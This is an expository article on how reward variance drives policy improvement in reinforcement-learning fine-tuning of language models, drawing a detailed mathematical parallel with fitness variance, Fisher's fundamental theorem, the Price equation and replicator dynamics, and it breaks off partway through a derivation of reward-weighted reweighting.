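# Reward variance as the driver of policy improvement in RL fine-tuning

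## What is reward variance, and why compare it with fitness variance?

Reinforcement learning fine-tuning is a stage in training a language model. The model writes answers to prompts, a scoring procedure gives each answer a number called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more probable. Reward variance measures how much the reward varies across the answers the model would give to one prompt. It matters because the algorithm adjusts the model based on how far each answer scored above or below other answers to the same prompt. Biologists describe natural selection similarly. Selection changes a population only while its types differ in fitness, the rate at which each type reproduces relative to the others.

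Suppose a prompt asks for the sum of the whole numbers from 1 to 20. The model writes eight answers, and a program gives a reward of 1 to each answer that ends in 210 and 0 to the rest. Two answers pair the numbers off (1 with 20, 2 with 19 and so on) and reach 210, while six add term by term and make a mistake. The average reward is 0.25, so the correct answers are 0.75 above it and the wrong ones 0.25 below. The algorithm uses these differences to make the two correct answers more probable and the other six less probable. Pairing becomes more probable because it occurs in answers with above-average rewards, without anyone having to identify it as the better method.

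Now suppose all eight answers are wrong. Every reward is 0, which is also the average, so the model can learn nothing from the reward. It also learns nothing from the reward if all eight answers are correct, because the checking program gives each one a 1, even if one is shorter or clearer than the others.

Eight answers per prompt is a realistic number. *GRPO++*, Wolfe's guide to training practice, lists the settings for the open model Olmo 3 as 64 prompts per batch with eight answers to each.

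### The policy, the reward and the update

The policy is the model being trained, treated as a probability distribution π(y | x) over answers y to a prompt x. The model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and the probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities. The starting policy usually comes from supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to predict the tokens of good answers that developers supply. Reinforcement learning needs only a way to score the answers the model itself writes.

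Scores come mainly from reward models and automatic checks. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, and developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict those preferences. The reward model then scores whatever the policy writes. Its score is a proxy reward, a stand-in for the quality people care about. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) treats that quality as a true reward that developers cannot measure directly. A verifiable reward comes from an automatic check, such as a program that matches the final answer to a math problem against the known one or runs generated code against test cases.

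The aim is to raise the average reward J, and the standard tool is the policy gradient:

$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}\big[\,r(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\big]$$

Here θ is the model's parameters, and the average is over prompts and over answers drawn from the policy. In the online textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert explains that the gradient of the log-probability is the direction in parameter space that makes answer y more probable, and that the reward scales the step in that direction.

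In this raw form, the update pushes up the probability of every answer with a positive reward, including the bad ones. Practitioners therefore subtract a baseline b from the reward, usually the average reward for that prompt, and call the difference the advantage. Subtracting b doesn't change the expected gradient, as long as b doesn't depend on the answer it applies to. The probabilities of all possible answers sum to one whatever the parameters are, so the average of ∇log π over the policy's answers is zero, and multiplying it by a fixed b still gives zero.

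The expected product of two quantities is their covariance when one of them averages zero. Since ∇log π averages zero, the policy gradient for a single prompt is the covariance between the reward and ∇log π. Han and Hu (2026), in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation*, build their analysis on this form. A constant has zero covariance with everything, so if every answer the policy could give earns the same reward, the exact gradient of the average reward for that prompt is zero, and drawing more answers will not help.

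Han and Hu also show a case where the baseline is not neutral. In large training systems, the software that generates answers gives slightly different probabilities from the software that updates the model. Engineers correct for the mismatch with weights, which they then truncate or clip. After clipping, adding a constant to every reward changes the expected update. Han and Hu recommend estimating the covariance directly, which makes the baseline neutral again.

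Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, takes its baseline from the sampled answers themselves. Older methods such as proximal policy optimization (PPO) train another network, often as large as the policy, to predict the reward. GRPO samples a group of G answers to the same prompt and computes the advantage of answer i as

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

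Every token in an answer receives that answer's advantage. *DeepSeekMath* used groups of 64 answers. The group mean includes the answer's own reward, which strictly violates the condition on baselines. Han and Hu show that, before the division, this only multiplies the update by (G−1)/G. For eight answers the factor is 7/8, and a slightly higher learning rate makes up for it.

For pass-or-fail rewards, *SPPO* (2026) derives a simpler formula. If a fraction p of the group succeeds, each success has an advantage of √((1−p)/p) and each failure has an advantage of −√(p/(1−p)). In the group with two correct answers, p is 0.25, so the correct answers get about +1.73 and the wrong ones about −0.58, and the eight advantages sum to zero. Software that computes the standard deviation with G−1 instead of G gives values about 6 percent smaller in magnitude.

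The formula becomes zero divided by zero when all eight rewards are equal. *SCOPE-RL* (2026) follows the usual practice of setting every advantage in such a group to zero. Other implementations add a small constant to the denominator, which has the same effect.

Researchers disagree about whether to divide by the standard deviation. The division enlarges advantages most on prompts where nearly every answer is right or nearly every answer is wrong. A lone success among eight answers gets an advantage of +2.65, compared with +1 for each success in an even split. Without the division, the figures are 0.875 and 0.5. Zeng, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Shrinking the Variance*, leave it out, citing work that found it biases the objective without improving results. Lambert sees a drawback to leaving it out, because a hard problem with one success may be the one most worth learning from.

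Many training runs also include a KL penalty. KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence measures how far the policy's distribution over answers has moved from that of a reference model, usually the supervised starting point. The objective becomes the average reward minus λ times the divergence, so a larger λ keeps the policy closer to the reference. *DeepSeekMath* put the penalty in the loss function, with a coefficient of 0.04. A group with equal rewards then still produces an update, which moves the policy back toward the reference model regardless of the quality of the answers. PPO-style RLHF instead subtracts the penalty from the reward, so answers with equal scores can end up with unequal totals. Lambert and Wolfe both report that developers of reasoning models often drop the penalty.

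### Reward variance for one prompt

Razin and colleagues define the reward variance for a policy and a prompt x as the expected squared distance of an answer's reward from the average reward:

$$\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}[r(x,y)]=\mathbb{E}_{y}\big[(r(x,y)-\mu(x))^2\big],\qquad \mu(x)=\mathbb{E}_{y}[r(x,y)]$$

An equivalent form makes the element of comparison visible. Draw two answers independently from the policy and call their rewards r and r′. Expanding the square gives

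$$\mathbb{E}[(r-r')^2]=\mathbb{E}[r^2]-2\,\mathbb{E}[r]\,\mathbb{E}[r']+\mathbb{E}[r'^2]=2\big(\mathbb{E}[r^2]-\mu^2\big)=2\,\mathrm{Var}[r]$$

The middle term splits into a product because the draws are independent, and the rest follows because both answers come from the same distribution. Reward variance is therefore half the expected squared difference between the rewards of two independent answers. It is large when two typical answers to the prompt tend to get very different rewards. An answer that would score very high but that the policy almost never writes adds almost nothing to the variance.

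With pass-or-fail rewards, two answers get different rewards only when one passes and the other fails. This happens with probability 2p(1−p), where p is now the policy's success rate. The variance is half that, p(1−p). It peaks at 0.25 when the policy succeeds half the time and falls to zero when the policy always fails or always succeeds.

Reward variance is a property of the policy, and a sampled group gives only an estimate of it. A policy that solves a problem one time in twenty has positive reward variance on that problem, but eight sampled answers will often all fail. A zero-variance group, meaning one whose sampled answers all received the same reward, can therefore come from a policy whose reward variance is positive.

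Reward variance also depends on the scale of the rewards. Multiplying all rewards by c multiplies their variance by c², so a reward model that scores from 0 to 10 has a hundred times the variance of the same model rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Razin and colleagues therefore normalize rewards before comparing reward models. Scale does not affect the GRPO advantage, because the standard deviation in its denominator grows by the same factor as the numerator.

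High reward variance also doesn't guarantee a useful update. *RAGEN-2* (2026), a study of models trained to act over many steps, notes that variance in observed rewards can come from real differences between answers or from noise in the evaluation. If a judge passed or failed each answer by tossing a coin, the reward variance would be 0.25, the maximum for a pass-or-fail reward. But the rewards would have no covariance with anything in the text, so the expected gradient would be zero and each actual update would be random.

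### Noise in the gradient, and differences between prompts

In reinforcement learning, "variance" more often means gradient-estimate variance, which Razin and colleagues warn against confusing with reward variance. Averaging over every possible answer is infeasible, so each update uses a gradient estimate g computed from a few samples. Gradient-estimate variance is the expected squared distance between g and the exact gradient, E‖g − ∇J‖². It is sampling noise, and practitioners try to reduce it. Sampling 64 answers per prompt instead of eight cuts the noise from sampling answers to roughly an eighth but does not change the reward variance.

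Gradient estimates can be noisy even when reward variance is zero. Suppose every answer to a prompt earns a reward of 1 and the algorithm uses no baseline. Reward variance and the exact gradient are both zero, but the estimate is the average of ∇log π over eight sampled answers, which is almost never zero, so the model moves in a random direction. Subtracting the group mean from each reward makes all eight weights zero and removes this noise. It doesn't affect the reward variance, because subtracting the same number from every reward doesn't change the differences between them.

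Average reward also varies from prompt to prompt, because some prompts are easier than others. Consider a batch of two prompts, one that the policy always solves and one that it never solves. The sixteen pooled rewards have a variance of 0.25, which looks like plenty to learn from, yet within each prompt there is none. The general relation is

$$\mathrm{Var}[r]=\mathbb{E}_x[\sigma^2(x)]+\mathrm{Var}_x[\mu(x)]$$

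where σ²(x) is the reward variance for prompt x. Only the σ² term reflects a choice between better and worse answers to the same question. The other term measures differences in difficulty.

A per-prompt baseline removes that difference in difficulty from the update. In the two-prompt batch, subtracting each prompt's mean from its rewards gives sixteen zeros. Subtracting the batch mean of 0.5 would raise the probability of all eight answers to the easy prompt and lower the probability of all eight answers to the hard one. These effects cancel in expectation but add noise to individual updates.

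The baseline is itself an estimate, though, and a poor one when each prompt has few answers. *Behavior Pack Optimization for Video MLLM Post-Training* (2026) analyzes the extreme case, where the baseline is a single reward from the same prompt. It finds that subtracting this baseline reduces noise only if the difficulty the two rewards share affects them more than their individual randomness does. Zeng and colleagues address the problem by blending the prompt's mean reward with the batch mean. In the simplest version of their method, the batch mean gets the weight v/(s+v), where v is the average reward variance divided by the number of answers per prompt and s is the variance of the true average rewards across prompts. The batch mean therefore gets more weight when there are fewer answers per prompt. In tests on math problems, with 64 prompts and four answers each, the blended baseline performed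 better than one built from each prompt's answers alone and gave less noisy gradient estimates.

### The comparison with natural selection

The parallel with evolution runs between one prompt and one population.

| Reinforcement learning fine-tuning | Natural selection |
|---|---|
| A possible answer to the prompt | A type in the population |
| The probability the policy gives the answer | The type's share of the population |
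| The answer's reward | The type's fitness |
| Average reward for the prompt | Mean fitness |
| Reward variance | Variance in fitness |
| One update | One generation |

Soma, Bouteiller and colleagues (2024), in *The Hive Mind is a Single Reinforcement Learning Agent*, draw most of these correspondences for a simpler learner that chooses repeatedly from a fixed list of options. They consider a very large population in which each member picks another at random and copies its type with a probability equal to the other's payoff. The shares of the types then change exactly as a single learner's choice probabilities change, on average, under one of the oldest reinforcement learning rules. Drawing a random individual from the population is the same operation as drawing an option from the learner's policy.

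In *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, the evolutionary biologist Frank (2025) makes the much broader claim that natural selection and most learning algorithms, including those that train neural networks, share a single mathematical structure. If so, results about how fast selection can improve a population may also apply to how fast training can improve a model. The comparison also has a practical motive. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes borrowing from population genetics to forecast, before training starts, which of a model's behaviors reinforcement learning will amplify.

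The comparison is inexact even in theory. In Soma and colleagues' setting, each option has its own entry in a list of probabilities, but a language model produces its answers to every prompt from one shared set of parameters. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) shows that ordinary gradient ascent on a weighted mixture of policies follows the standard equation of selection closely but not exactly. Later sections test how far the comparison holds in the mathematics and in the training of actual models.

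## Why does natural selection depend on variance in fitness?

The link between selection and variance is easiest to see in organisms that copy themselves exactly, such as several strains of bacteria growing in one flask. Strain i has P_i members, and its fitness f_i is its growth rate, measured as births minus deaths per member per unit of time, so dP_i/dt = f_i P_i.

What matters for selection is each strain's share of the flask, p_i = P_i / ΣP_j. Baez (2021), in *The Fundamental Theorem of Natural Selection*, applies the quotient rule to this fraction and obtains the replicator equation:

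$$\frac{dp_i}{dt}=(f_i-\bar f)\,p_i,\qquad \bar f=\sum_i p_i f_i$$

A strain's share of the population grows only if the strain grows faster than the mean growth rate f̄. If all strains grow at the same rate, their shares stay fixed, no matter how high that rate is.

Mean fitness can change because the shares change or because the growth rates do:

$$\frac{d\bar f}{dt}=\sum_i \frac{dp_i}{dt}f_i+\sum_i p_i\frac{df_i}{dt}$$

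With constant growth rates, only the sum over changing shares remains. Substituting the replicator equation gives

$$\frac{d\bar f}{dt}=\sum_i p_i(f_i-\bar f)f_i=\sum_i p_i(f_i-\bar f)^2=\mathrm{Var}(f)$$

The middle step subtracts f̄ from the last factor, which changes nothing because the deviations from the mean average to zero.

The square appears because a strain's deviation from the mean determines both how fast the strain gains or loses share and how much each unit of that share moves the mean. Below-average strains therefore contribute too, since the mean rises when they shrink.

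### Separate generations

Annual plants and many insects breed in separate generations. Let w_i be the number of offspring that each member of type i leaves. The type's share in the next generation is p_i w_i / w̄, where w̄ is the mean number of offspring, and the new mean fitness is

$$\bar w'=\frac{\sum_i p_i w_i^2}{\bar w}=\frac{\bar w^2+\mathrm{Var}(w)}{\bar w}=\bar w+\frac{\mathrm{Var}(w)}{\bar w}$$

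Suppose a population has 100 members with fitness 1 and 100 with fitness 2, where fitness is the number of offspring each member leaves. Mean fitness is 1.5 and the variance is 0.25. The next generation has 100 members of the first type and 200 of the second, so its mean fitness is (1 + 2 + 2)/3, or 1.667. The gain of 0.167 is the variance divided by the mean, 0.25/1.5. If the two types had fitness 10 and 11, the variance would still be 0.25, but the gain would be only 0.024, because one extra offspring is a proportionally smaller advantage when the other type already leaves ten.

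The continuous and discrete results measure fitness on different scales. Ahmed, Goodgold and Kothari (2025), in *Cumulants, Moments and Selection*, write R for a type's growth factor over one generation and r for its continuous growth rate, with R = e^r. Mean r rises at a rate equal to the variance of r, while mean R rises each generation by the variance of R divided by mean R. In the example, the values of r are 0 and 0.693, with a variance of 0.120. Mean r rises by 0.116 over the generation, slightly less than 0.120, because the variance falls during that time. Both results assume no mutation or genetic recombination, a constant environment and a population large enough to ignore chance.

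### Fisher's theorem and additive variance

In *The Genetical Theory of Natural Selection* (1930), the statistician and geneticist Ronald Fisher wrote that "the rate of increase in fitness of any organism at any time" equals "its genetic variance in fitness at that time". He called this the fundamental theorem of natural selection and compared it to the second law of thermodynamics.

Fisher meant the theorem to cover organisms that reproduce sexually. Most animals and plants carry two copies of each gene and pass on only one, so a combination of genes that made a parent successful may break up in its offspring. *Genetic variance* in Fisher's statement therefore has a narrow meaning, which biologists now call additive genetic variance. *Statistical Genetics and Evolution of Quantitative Traits* (2011) attributes this restriction to the uncertainty that sexual reproduction creates about how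 closely offspring will resemble their parents.

For a gene with two versions, or alleles, A and B, the additive variance is calculated from the straight line that best relates the fitness of each genotype (AA, AB and BB) to its number of A copies, with common genotypes given more weight. The additive variance is the variance of the fitness values that the line predicts. With many genes, a multiple regression replaces the line.

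Grafen (2018), in *The left hand side of the Fundamental Theorem of Natural Selection*, gives an example in which fitness increases linearly with the number of A alleles. Genotypes AA, AB and BB have fitnesses of 1.1, 1.0 and 0.9, and make up 20, 40 and 40 percent of the population. Mean fitness is 0.98 and the variance is 0.0056, all of it additive. Dividing the variance by the mean gives a predicted gain of 0.0057, and under random mating mean fitness does rise to 0.9857.

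An example from Ahmed and colleagues shows that fitness can vary without any additive variance. AA has a fitness of 1, AB has 1.2 and BB has 0.01. When B makes up 14.4 percent of the gene copies, A and B leave equally many descendants on average, because B's advantage in AB individuals balances its disadvantage in BB individuals. Under random mating, the total variance in fitness is then about 0.029. But the best-fitting line of fitness against the number of B copies is flat, so the additive variance is zero and selection no longer changes the allele frequencies.

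Some readers wrongly took the word "additive" to mean that Fisher ignored interactions between genes. Frank (2011), in *Wright's adaptive landscape versus Fisher's fundamental theorem*, explains that an allele's average effect takes account of all the gene combinations in which the allele currently occurs. The average effect can change when those combinations change.

### Forty years of misreading

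For four decades, nearly everyone thought Fisher's fundamental theorem described the total change in a population's mean fitness. That version is not generally true, and geneticists found many conditions under which mean fitness falls. Ewens (1989), in *An interpretation and proof of the fundamental theorem of natural selection*, points to difficulties when several genes affect fitness together. Commentators concluded that the theorem needed special assumptions, such as random mating and no interaction between genes, although Fisher had insisted that it was exact.

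Frank partly blames the geneticist Sewall Wright, who pictured evolution as a population climbing a landscape whose height is mean fitness. Wright repeatedly cited the theorem as giving the rate of the climb. Fisher objected but seldom explained the theorem again.

Fisher's writing also made the theorem hard to understand. Price (1972), in *Fisher's 'fundamental theorem' made clear*, found that Fisher meant only the part of the change that selection causes, but usually didn't say so. Fisher had no symbol for that part. The 1958 edition added to the confusion by printing old and new versions of the same passage one after the other, probably because of a misunderstanding with the publisher.

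In Price's reconstruction, mean fitness M is a sum over alleles, M = ΣbQ, where Q is an allele's frequency and b its average effect on fitness. With primes for values a moment later, the total change splits exactly in two:

$$\Delta M=\sum b\,\Delta Q+\sum Q'\,\Delta b$$

The sum with ΔQ is the part due to selection. It is the change in mean fitness that the new gene frequencies would cause if every allele kept its old effect, and it equals the additive variance per unit of time. The sum with Δb is the part due to changes in the alleles' effects. Fisher called anything that changes these effects a change of environment, including crowding, competitors, climate and even changes in how the genes are combined. Frank (2026) shows in *Causal attribution by the chain rule* that this split is the ordinary product rule applied to finite differences.

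The two parts can conflict, as they do with selfish behavior. Gardner (2017), in *The purpose of adaptation*, describes a population in which selfish individuals always do better than their neighbors but make life worse for all. Suppose selfish individuals grow faster than unselfish ones by 0.5, and everyone's growth rate falls by 0.1 for each ten-percentage-point rise in the selfish share. When half the population is selfish, the variance in fitness is 0.0625, so selection adds 0.0625 to mean fitness per unit of time. Under the replicator equation, the selfish share rises at a rate of 0.125, so the worsening social environment subtracts 0.125. Mean fitness therefore falls at a rate of 0.0625, although selection favors the fitter type throughout.

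Fisher expected the two parts roughly to cancel in nature. A species whose mean growth rate stayed above zero would overrun the earth, and one whose rate stayed below zero would die out. Ten pages after the theorem, Fisher gave an equation for the total change, which Grafen (2020), in *A simple completion of Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection*, revives:

$$\frac{dM}{dt}=W-D-\frac{M}{C}$$

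W is the additive variance, D is the rate at which the environment deteriorates, and M/C, with C a constant, represents crowding.

### Does the selection part matter on its own?

Price judged the theorem correct but less important than Fisher believed. The standard of fitness shifts from moment to moment, so selection can keep improving a population by the current standard without raising fitness on any fixed scale. Grafen writes that Warren Ewens and A. W. F. Edwards broadly agreed with Price. In *On the interpretation and relevance of the Fundamental Theorem of Natural Selection*, Ewens and Lessard (2015) reject both usual descriptions of the partial change, as the change due to gene frequencies and as the change due to selection. They also doubt the theorem's long-term relevance. *A Historical Study on Ronald Aylmer Fisher's "Fundamental Theorem of Natural Selection"* reports that Ewens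 called the theorem flawed in 2024.

Grafen's defense uses a test case in which plants fertilize themselves and all leave the same number of offspring. There is no selection, so a measure of selection should be zero. Yet the frequency of AB plants halves each generation as AA and BB plants replace them, and average height changes unless AB plants are exactly intermediate. The frequencies of the alleles A and B stay the same, so the additive part of the change in height is zero. Grafen concludes that the non-additive part, which accounts for the whole change, cannot belong in a measure of selection.

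Grafen's later model qualifies this. In the model, a trait has a best value, and fitness falls on either side of it. If the population is centered on that value, the additive variance in fitness is zero, because a small change in the trait has no first-order effect on fitness. Individuals far from the best value still leave fewer offspring, so selection narrows the trait's spread and raises mean fitness. Grafen accepts that Fisher's measure captures only the directional effect of selection, not this stabilizing one.

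Frank sees no prospect of agreement between people who want the full change and people who want to isolate one force, as a physicist isolates gravity from friction. The algebra of the partial change is sound, but predicting whether a population's mean fitness will rise also requires the rest of the change, which the theorem does not include.

### The Price equation

Price also found a way to separate selection from everything else for any trait. Let q_i be the share of parents of type i and z_i their trait value. Let q_i′ be the share of offspring that descend from type i, and z_i′ the average trait value of those offspring. Adding and subtracting Σq_i′z_i gives

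$$\Delta\bar z=\sum q_i'z_i'-\sum q_iz_i=\sum (q_i'-q_i)z_i+\sum q_i'(z_i'-z_i)$$

Since q_i′ = q_i w_i / w̄, this becomes the Price equation:

$$\bar w\,\Delta\bar z=\mathrm{Cov}(w,z)+\mathbb{E}[w\,\Delta z]$$

The covariance is the selection part, and it is positive when individuals with high trait values leave more offspring. The expectation is the transmission part, and it measures how offspring differ from their parents. If the trait is fitness itself and offspring are exactly as fit as their parents, the transmission part is zero. Cov(w, w) is the variance of w, which gives the earlier result, Var(w)/w̄.

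When mutation keeps the transmission part from vanishing, selection can continue without raising mean fitness. Ahmed and colleagues simulated 4,000 generations of a population that began with a million individuals, using mutation rates based on influenza. Each individual had a 20 percent chance of a harmful mutation. Mean fitness settled near 0.80 with a variance of 0.035. Selection must then add about 0.044 (0.035/0.80) to mean fitness in every generation, and mutation removes the same amount, so the mean stays constant while the variance persists.

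Critics object that the Price equation is true by construction, and compare it to the footballer Johan Cruyff's advice to score one more goal than the opponent. Frank (2012) quotes this comparison in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*. Frank agrees that the equation is an identity but defends it as a way to show what different models have in common. Predicting a second generation requires the covariance and the transmission part in the new population, which the identity alone does not provide.

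### Why variance must be heritable

Animal and plant breeders met the transmission problem in practice. They write an individual's trait as z = g + e, where the breeding value g is the part it passes on, on average, and e is the rest, such as the effects of soil, weather and luck. Offspring then differ from the parent's own value by −e on average. Setting mean fitness to 1 for simplicity, Frank puts this into the Price equation:

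$$\Delta\bar z=\mathrm{Cov}(w,g)+\mathrm{Cov}(w,e)-\mathrm{Cov}(w,e)=\mathrm{Cov}(w,g)$$

Selection does favor parents with a lucky e, but their offspring lose exactly that advantage. A further assumption leads to the breeder's equation:

$$R=h^2S,\qquad h^2=\frac{\mathrm{Var}(g)}{\mathrm{Var}(z)}$$

The selection differential, S, is the difference between the trait's average among the chosen parents and its average in the whole population. The response, R, is the change in the trait's average from the parents' generation to the offspring's. Heritability, h², is the fraction of the trait's variance that comes from breeding values.

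Suppose a field of wheat averages 100 cm in height and a breeder sows seed only from plants averaging 110 cm, so the selection differential S is 10 cm. With a heritability of 0.4, the next crop would average 104 cm in the same conditions. If the tall plants were tall only because they grew in better soil, heritability would be zero and the next crop would average 100 cm again, however strictly the breeder selected.

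Queller (2017), in *Fundamental Theorems of Evolution*, identifies the extra assumption behind the breeder's equation: genes for the trait must affect fitness only through the trait, and fitness must depend linearly on it. The equation can give the wrong answer for height, for example, if genes for height also affect resistance to disease. Queller also recovers Fisher's theorem by taking fitness itself as the trait, so that Cov(w, g) equals Var(g), the additive variance. If some individuals leave many more offspring purely by luck, fitness varies but the additive variance is zero, so selection does not increase mean fitness.

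### Change without improvement

Baez gives the variance a meaning that survives when mean fitness falls. The idea is to measure how fast the population's composition changes, using the Fisher metric, a way of measuring distance between probability distributions. The squared speed in this metric is

$$\sum_i\frac{(dp_i/dt)^2}{p_i}=\sum_i p_i(f_i-\bar f)^2=\mathrm{Var}(f)$$

The middle expression follows from the replicator equation. Dividing by p_i gives the same change in share more weight when the type is rare, so a rise from 1 to 2 percent counts for more than a rise from 50 to 51 percent.

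In the selfishness example, the selfish share rises at a rate of 0.125 and the unselfish share falls at the same rate. The squared speed is 0.125²/0.5 + 0.125²/0.5 = 0.0625, which equals the variance in fitness. Mean fitness is falling, but the variance still determines how fast the composition changes. Over a short time t, the KL divergence of the new composition from the old one is about ½Var(f)t².

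The theorem allows a type's fitness to depend on the numbers of every type, and Baez notes that almost any system of growth equations fits this form. This is true only if fitness means a type's total growth per member, whatever the source of that growth. For example, if mutation keeps adding new members to a rare type, they raise its fitness even though the type's existing members did not produce them.

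### Which statements are exact?

The results below hold exactly under the conditions in the right-hand column. All except the Price equation assume a population large enough that chance can be ignored.

| Result | Conditions |
|---|---|
| Mean fitness rises at a rate equal to Var(f) | Continuous growth, exact copying and constant fitness for each type |
| Mean fitness gains Var(w)/w̄ per generation | Separate generations, exact copying and constant fitness for each type |
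| The selection part of the change in mean fitness equals the additive variance (divided by mean fitness for separate generations) | Each parent passes on either copy of a gene with equal chance; the effects of genes may change |
| Price equation | A complete record of which offspring descend from which parents |
| Breeder's equation | Offspring receive breeding values only, and genes for the trait affect fitness only through a straight-line effect of the trait |
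| Squared speed in the Fisher metric equals Var(f) | Fitness means total growth per member, and no type is absent |

Each result covers a single moment or a single generation. Forecasting further ahead also requires knowing the later variances and any change in the environment. According to Diamant, in *Evolutionary and Ecological Processes Determining the Properties of the G Matrix*, Steinar Engen and Bernt-Erik Sæther showed that Fisher's theorem cannot predict how fast a population will respond to environmental change when chance, mutation and fluctuating conditions affect the population.

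## Is a policy update the same mathematics as selection?

Whether a policy update matches selection exactly depends on the update rule and on how the model stores its probabilities. In the simplest case, the policy has a separate adjustable number for each answer.

Suppose the policy gives only three answers to the earlier prompt, which asks for the sum of the whole numbers from 1 to 20. The first shows its working but contains a mistake, and gets a reward of 0. The second gives the correct total, 210, without working, and gets 0.5. The third reaches 210 with sound working, and gets 1. Their probabilities are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The mean reward is 0.2, so the advantages are −0.2, 0.3 and 0.8, and the reward variance is 0.7 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.09 + 0.1 × 0.64 = 0.11.

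The policy stores a number z_i, the logit, for each answer i. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities:

$$\pi_i=\frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

If an update moves the logits at speeds v_i = dz_i/dt, differentiating the softmax gives

$$\frac{d\pi_i}{dt}=\pi_i(v_i-\bar v),\qquad \bar v=\sum_j\pi_jv_j$$

This has the form of the replicator equation, with logit speed in place of fitness. Multiplying by the rewards and summing gives the rate at which the average reward J rises:

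$$\frac{dJ}{dt}=\sum_i\pi_i(v_i-\bar v)\,r_i=\mathrm{Cov}(r,v)$$

The average reward rises when the logits of high-reward answers grow faster than those of low-reward answers. Update rules differ in how fast they change each logit.

### The natural gradient

For a softmax policy, the ordinary gradient of J with respect to logit z_i is π_iA_i, the probability of answer i times its advantage. Equal changes in logits can move the distribution by very different amounts. The natural gradient corrects for this by multiplying the ordinary gradient by the inverse of the Fisher information matrix F, which measures how far small changes in the logits move the distribution. With one free logit per answer, the entries of F are π_i − π_i² on the diagonal and −π_iπ_j elsewhere.

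Multiplying F by the list of rewards gives, in position i,

$$(Fr)_i=\pi_ir_i-\pi_i\sum_j\pi_jr_j=\pi_iA_i$$

This is the ordinary gradient, so undoing F recovers the rewards themselves, and v_i = r_i. (Strictly, F can be undone only up to a constant added to every logit, which does not affect the probabilities.) Substituting v_i = r_i gives

$$\frac{d\pi_i}{dt}=\pi_i(r_i-\bar r),\qquad \frac{dJ}{dt}=\mathrm{Cov}(r,r)=\mathrm{Var}(r)$$

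The first equation is exactly the replicator equation, with reward as fitness. In the example, the average reward initially rises at 0.11 per unit of time. *Conjugate Natural Selection* (Raab, de Alfaro and Liu, 2022) credits the exact match to earlier work, including papers by Marc Harper from 2009.

### The ordinary gradient

Training normally follows the ordinary gradient, which sets v_i = π_iA_i. The average reward then rises at the rate

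$$\frac{dJ}{dt}=\sum_i\pi_i^2A_i^2$$

Each term in the rate is the matching term of the variance multiplied by π_i. Since probabilities are at most 1, the rate cannot exceed the variance for the same step size. In the example, the rate is 0.49 × 0.04 + 0.04 × 0.09 + 0.01 × 0.64 = 0.0296, about 27 percent of the variance.

The extra factor arises because the training examples are sampled from the policy itself. An answer with probability 0.1 appears in about a tenth of the samples, so its logit is pushed only about a tenth of the time. The natural gradient compensates for this rarity.

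| Reward | Probability | Change in probability, natural gradient | Change in probability, ordinary gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.7 | −0.140 | −0.0434 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | +0.060 | +0.0276 |
| 1 | 0.1 | +0.080 | +0.0158 |

The natural gradient shifts more probability to the best answer than to the bare total. The ordinary gradient shifts more to the bare total, because it is twice as common as the best answer.

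The gap widens as good answers become rarer. Suppose there are only two answers, a right one with probability 0.01 and reward 1, and a wrong one with reward 0. The variance is 0.0099, but the ordinary-gradient rate is 0.000196, about fifty times smaller. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) finds a similar slowdown in a model of GRPO with pass-or-fail rewards. If p is the probability of a wrong answer, the replicator equation makes p fall in proportion to p(1−p) times the difference in fitness between right and wrong answers. The GRPO model squares the p(1−p) factor, although dividing by the standard deviation offsets part of the slowdown. *CGL* (2026), which concerns models that operate graphical interfaces, derives the same rule, that GRPO moves a logit in proportion to probability times advantage.

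The ordinary gradient also favors some answers over others that are equally good. Under the replicator equation, two answers with the same reward keep the same ratio of probabilities. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* proves that under the ordinary gradient, if two options share the top reward, the one that starts out more probable keeps increasing its lead.

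The ordinary gradient also depends on how many wordings each answer has. Suppose each of the three answers comes in ten equally likely wordings, each with its own logit. The reward variance is still 0.11, but the ordinary-gradient rate falls from 0.0296 to 0.00296. The choice of coordinates matters too. Applying the ordinary gradient to the probabilities instead of the logits gives another process, the projection dynamic, in which an answer's current share has no effect on how fast that share changes (*Momentum Accelerates Evolutionary Dynamics*, 2020). The natural gradient does not depend on how the distribution is parameterized (*Information-geometric optimization with natural selection*, 2019).

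*Neural Replicator Dynamics* (Hennes, Morrill et al., 2019) showed that the extra factor can be a practical problem in games, where a move that fails against one strategy may succeed against another. In one test, a player wins by matching an opponent who plays heads for the first 40 percent of the rounds and tails for the rest. A player trained with the ordinary gradient learns to play heads, so tails has become rare by the time the opponent switches, and its logit recovers slowly. When the researchers added a third move that always loses, this player's shortfall against the best fixed choice grew in proportion to the length of the game. The shortfall stayed constant for a player that reweighted its moves exponentially by their accumulated payoffs.

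Neural Replicator Dynamics, the remedy proposed by Hennes and colleagues, changes one line of the training algorithm so that each logit moves by its advantage, without the extra factor of π_i. When the logits can be adjusted independently, this is the replicator equation. In a neural network, it applies the natural gradient only at the output, where logits become probabilities, and the ordinary gradient everywhere else. The researchers tested it on small networks playing Kuhn poker, Leduc poker and the bidding game Goofspiel, and repeatedly reversed the rewards during training. In all three games, the new rule approached optimal play faster than the ordinary gradient and ended closer to it. The largest game had only 2,124 distinct decision situations, so the result is weak evidence of how the rule would perform in a language model.

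### Reweighting answers by their rewards

Another way to update a policy is to choose the new distribution q directly, by maximizing its average reward minus λ times its KL divergence from the current policy π. Setting the derivative with respect to each q_i to zero, while keeping the probabilities summing to one, gives

$$q_i=\frac{\pi_i\,e^{\beta r_i}}{Z},\qquad \beta=\frac1\lambda,\qquad Z=\sum_j\pi_j\,e^{\beta r_j}$$

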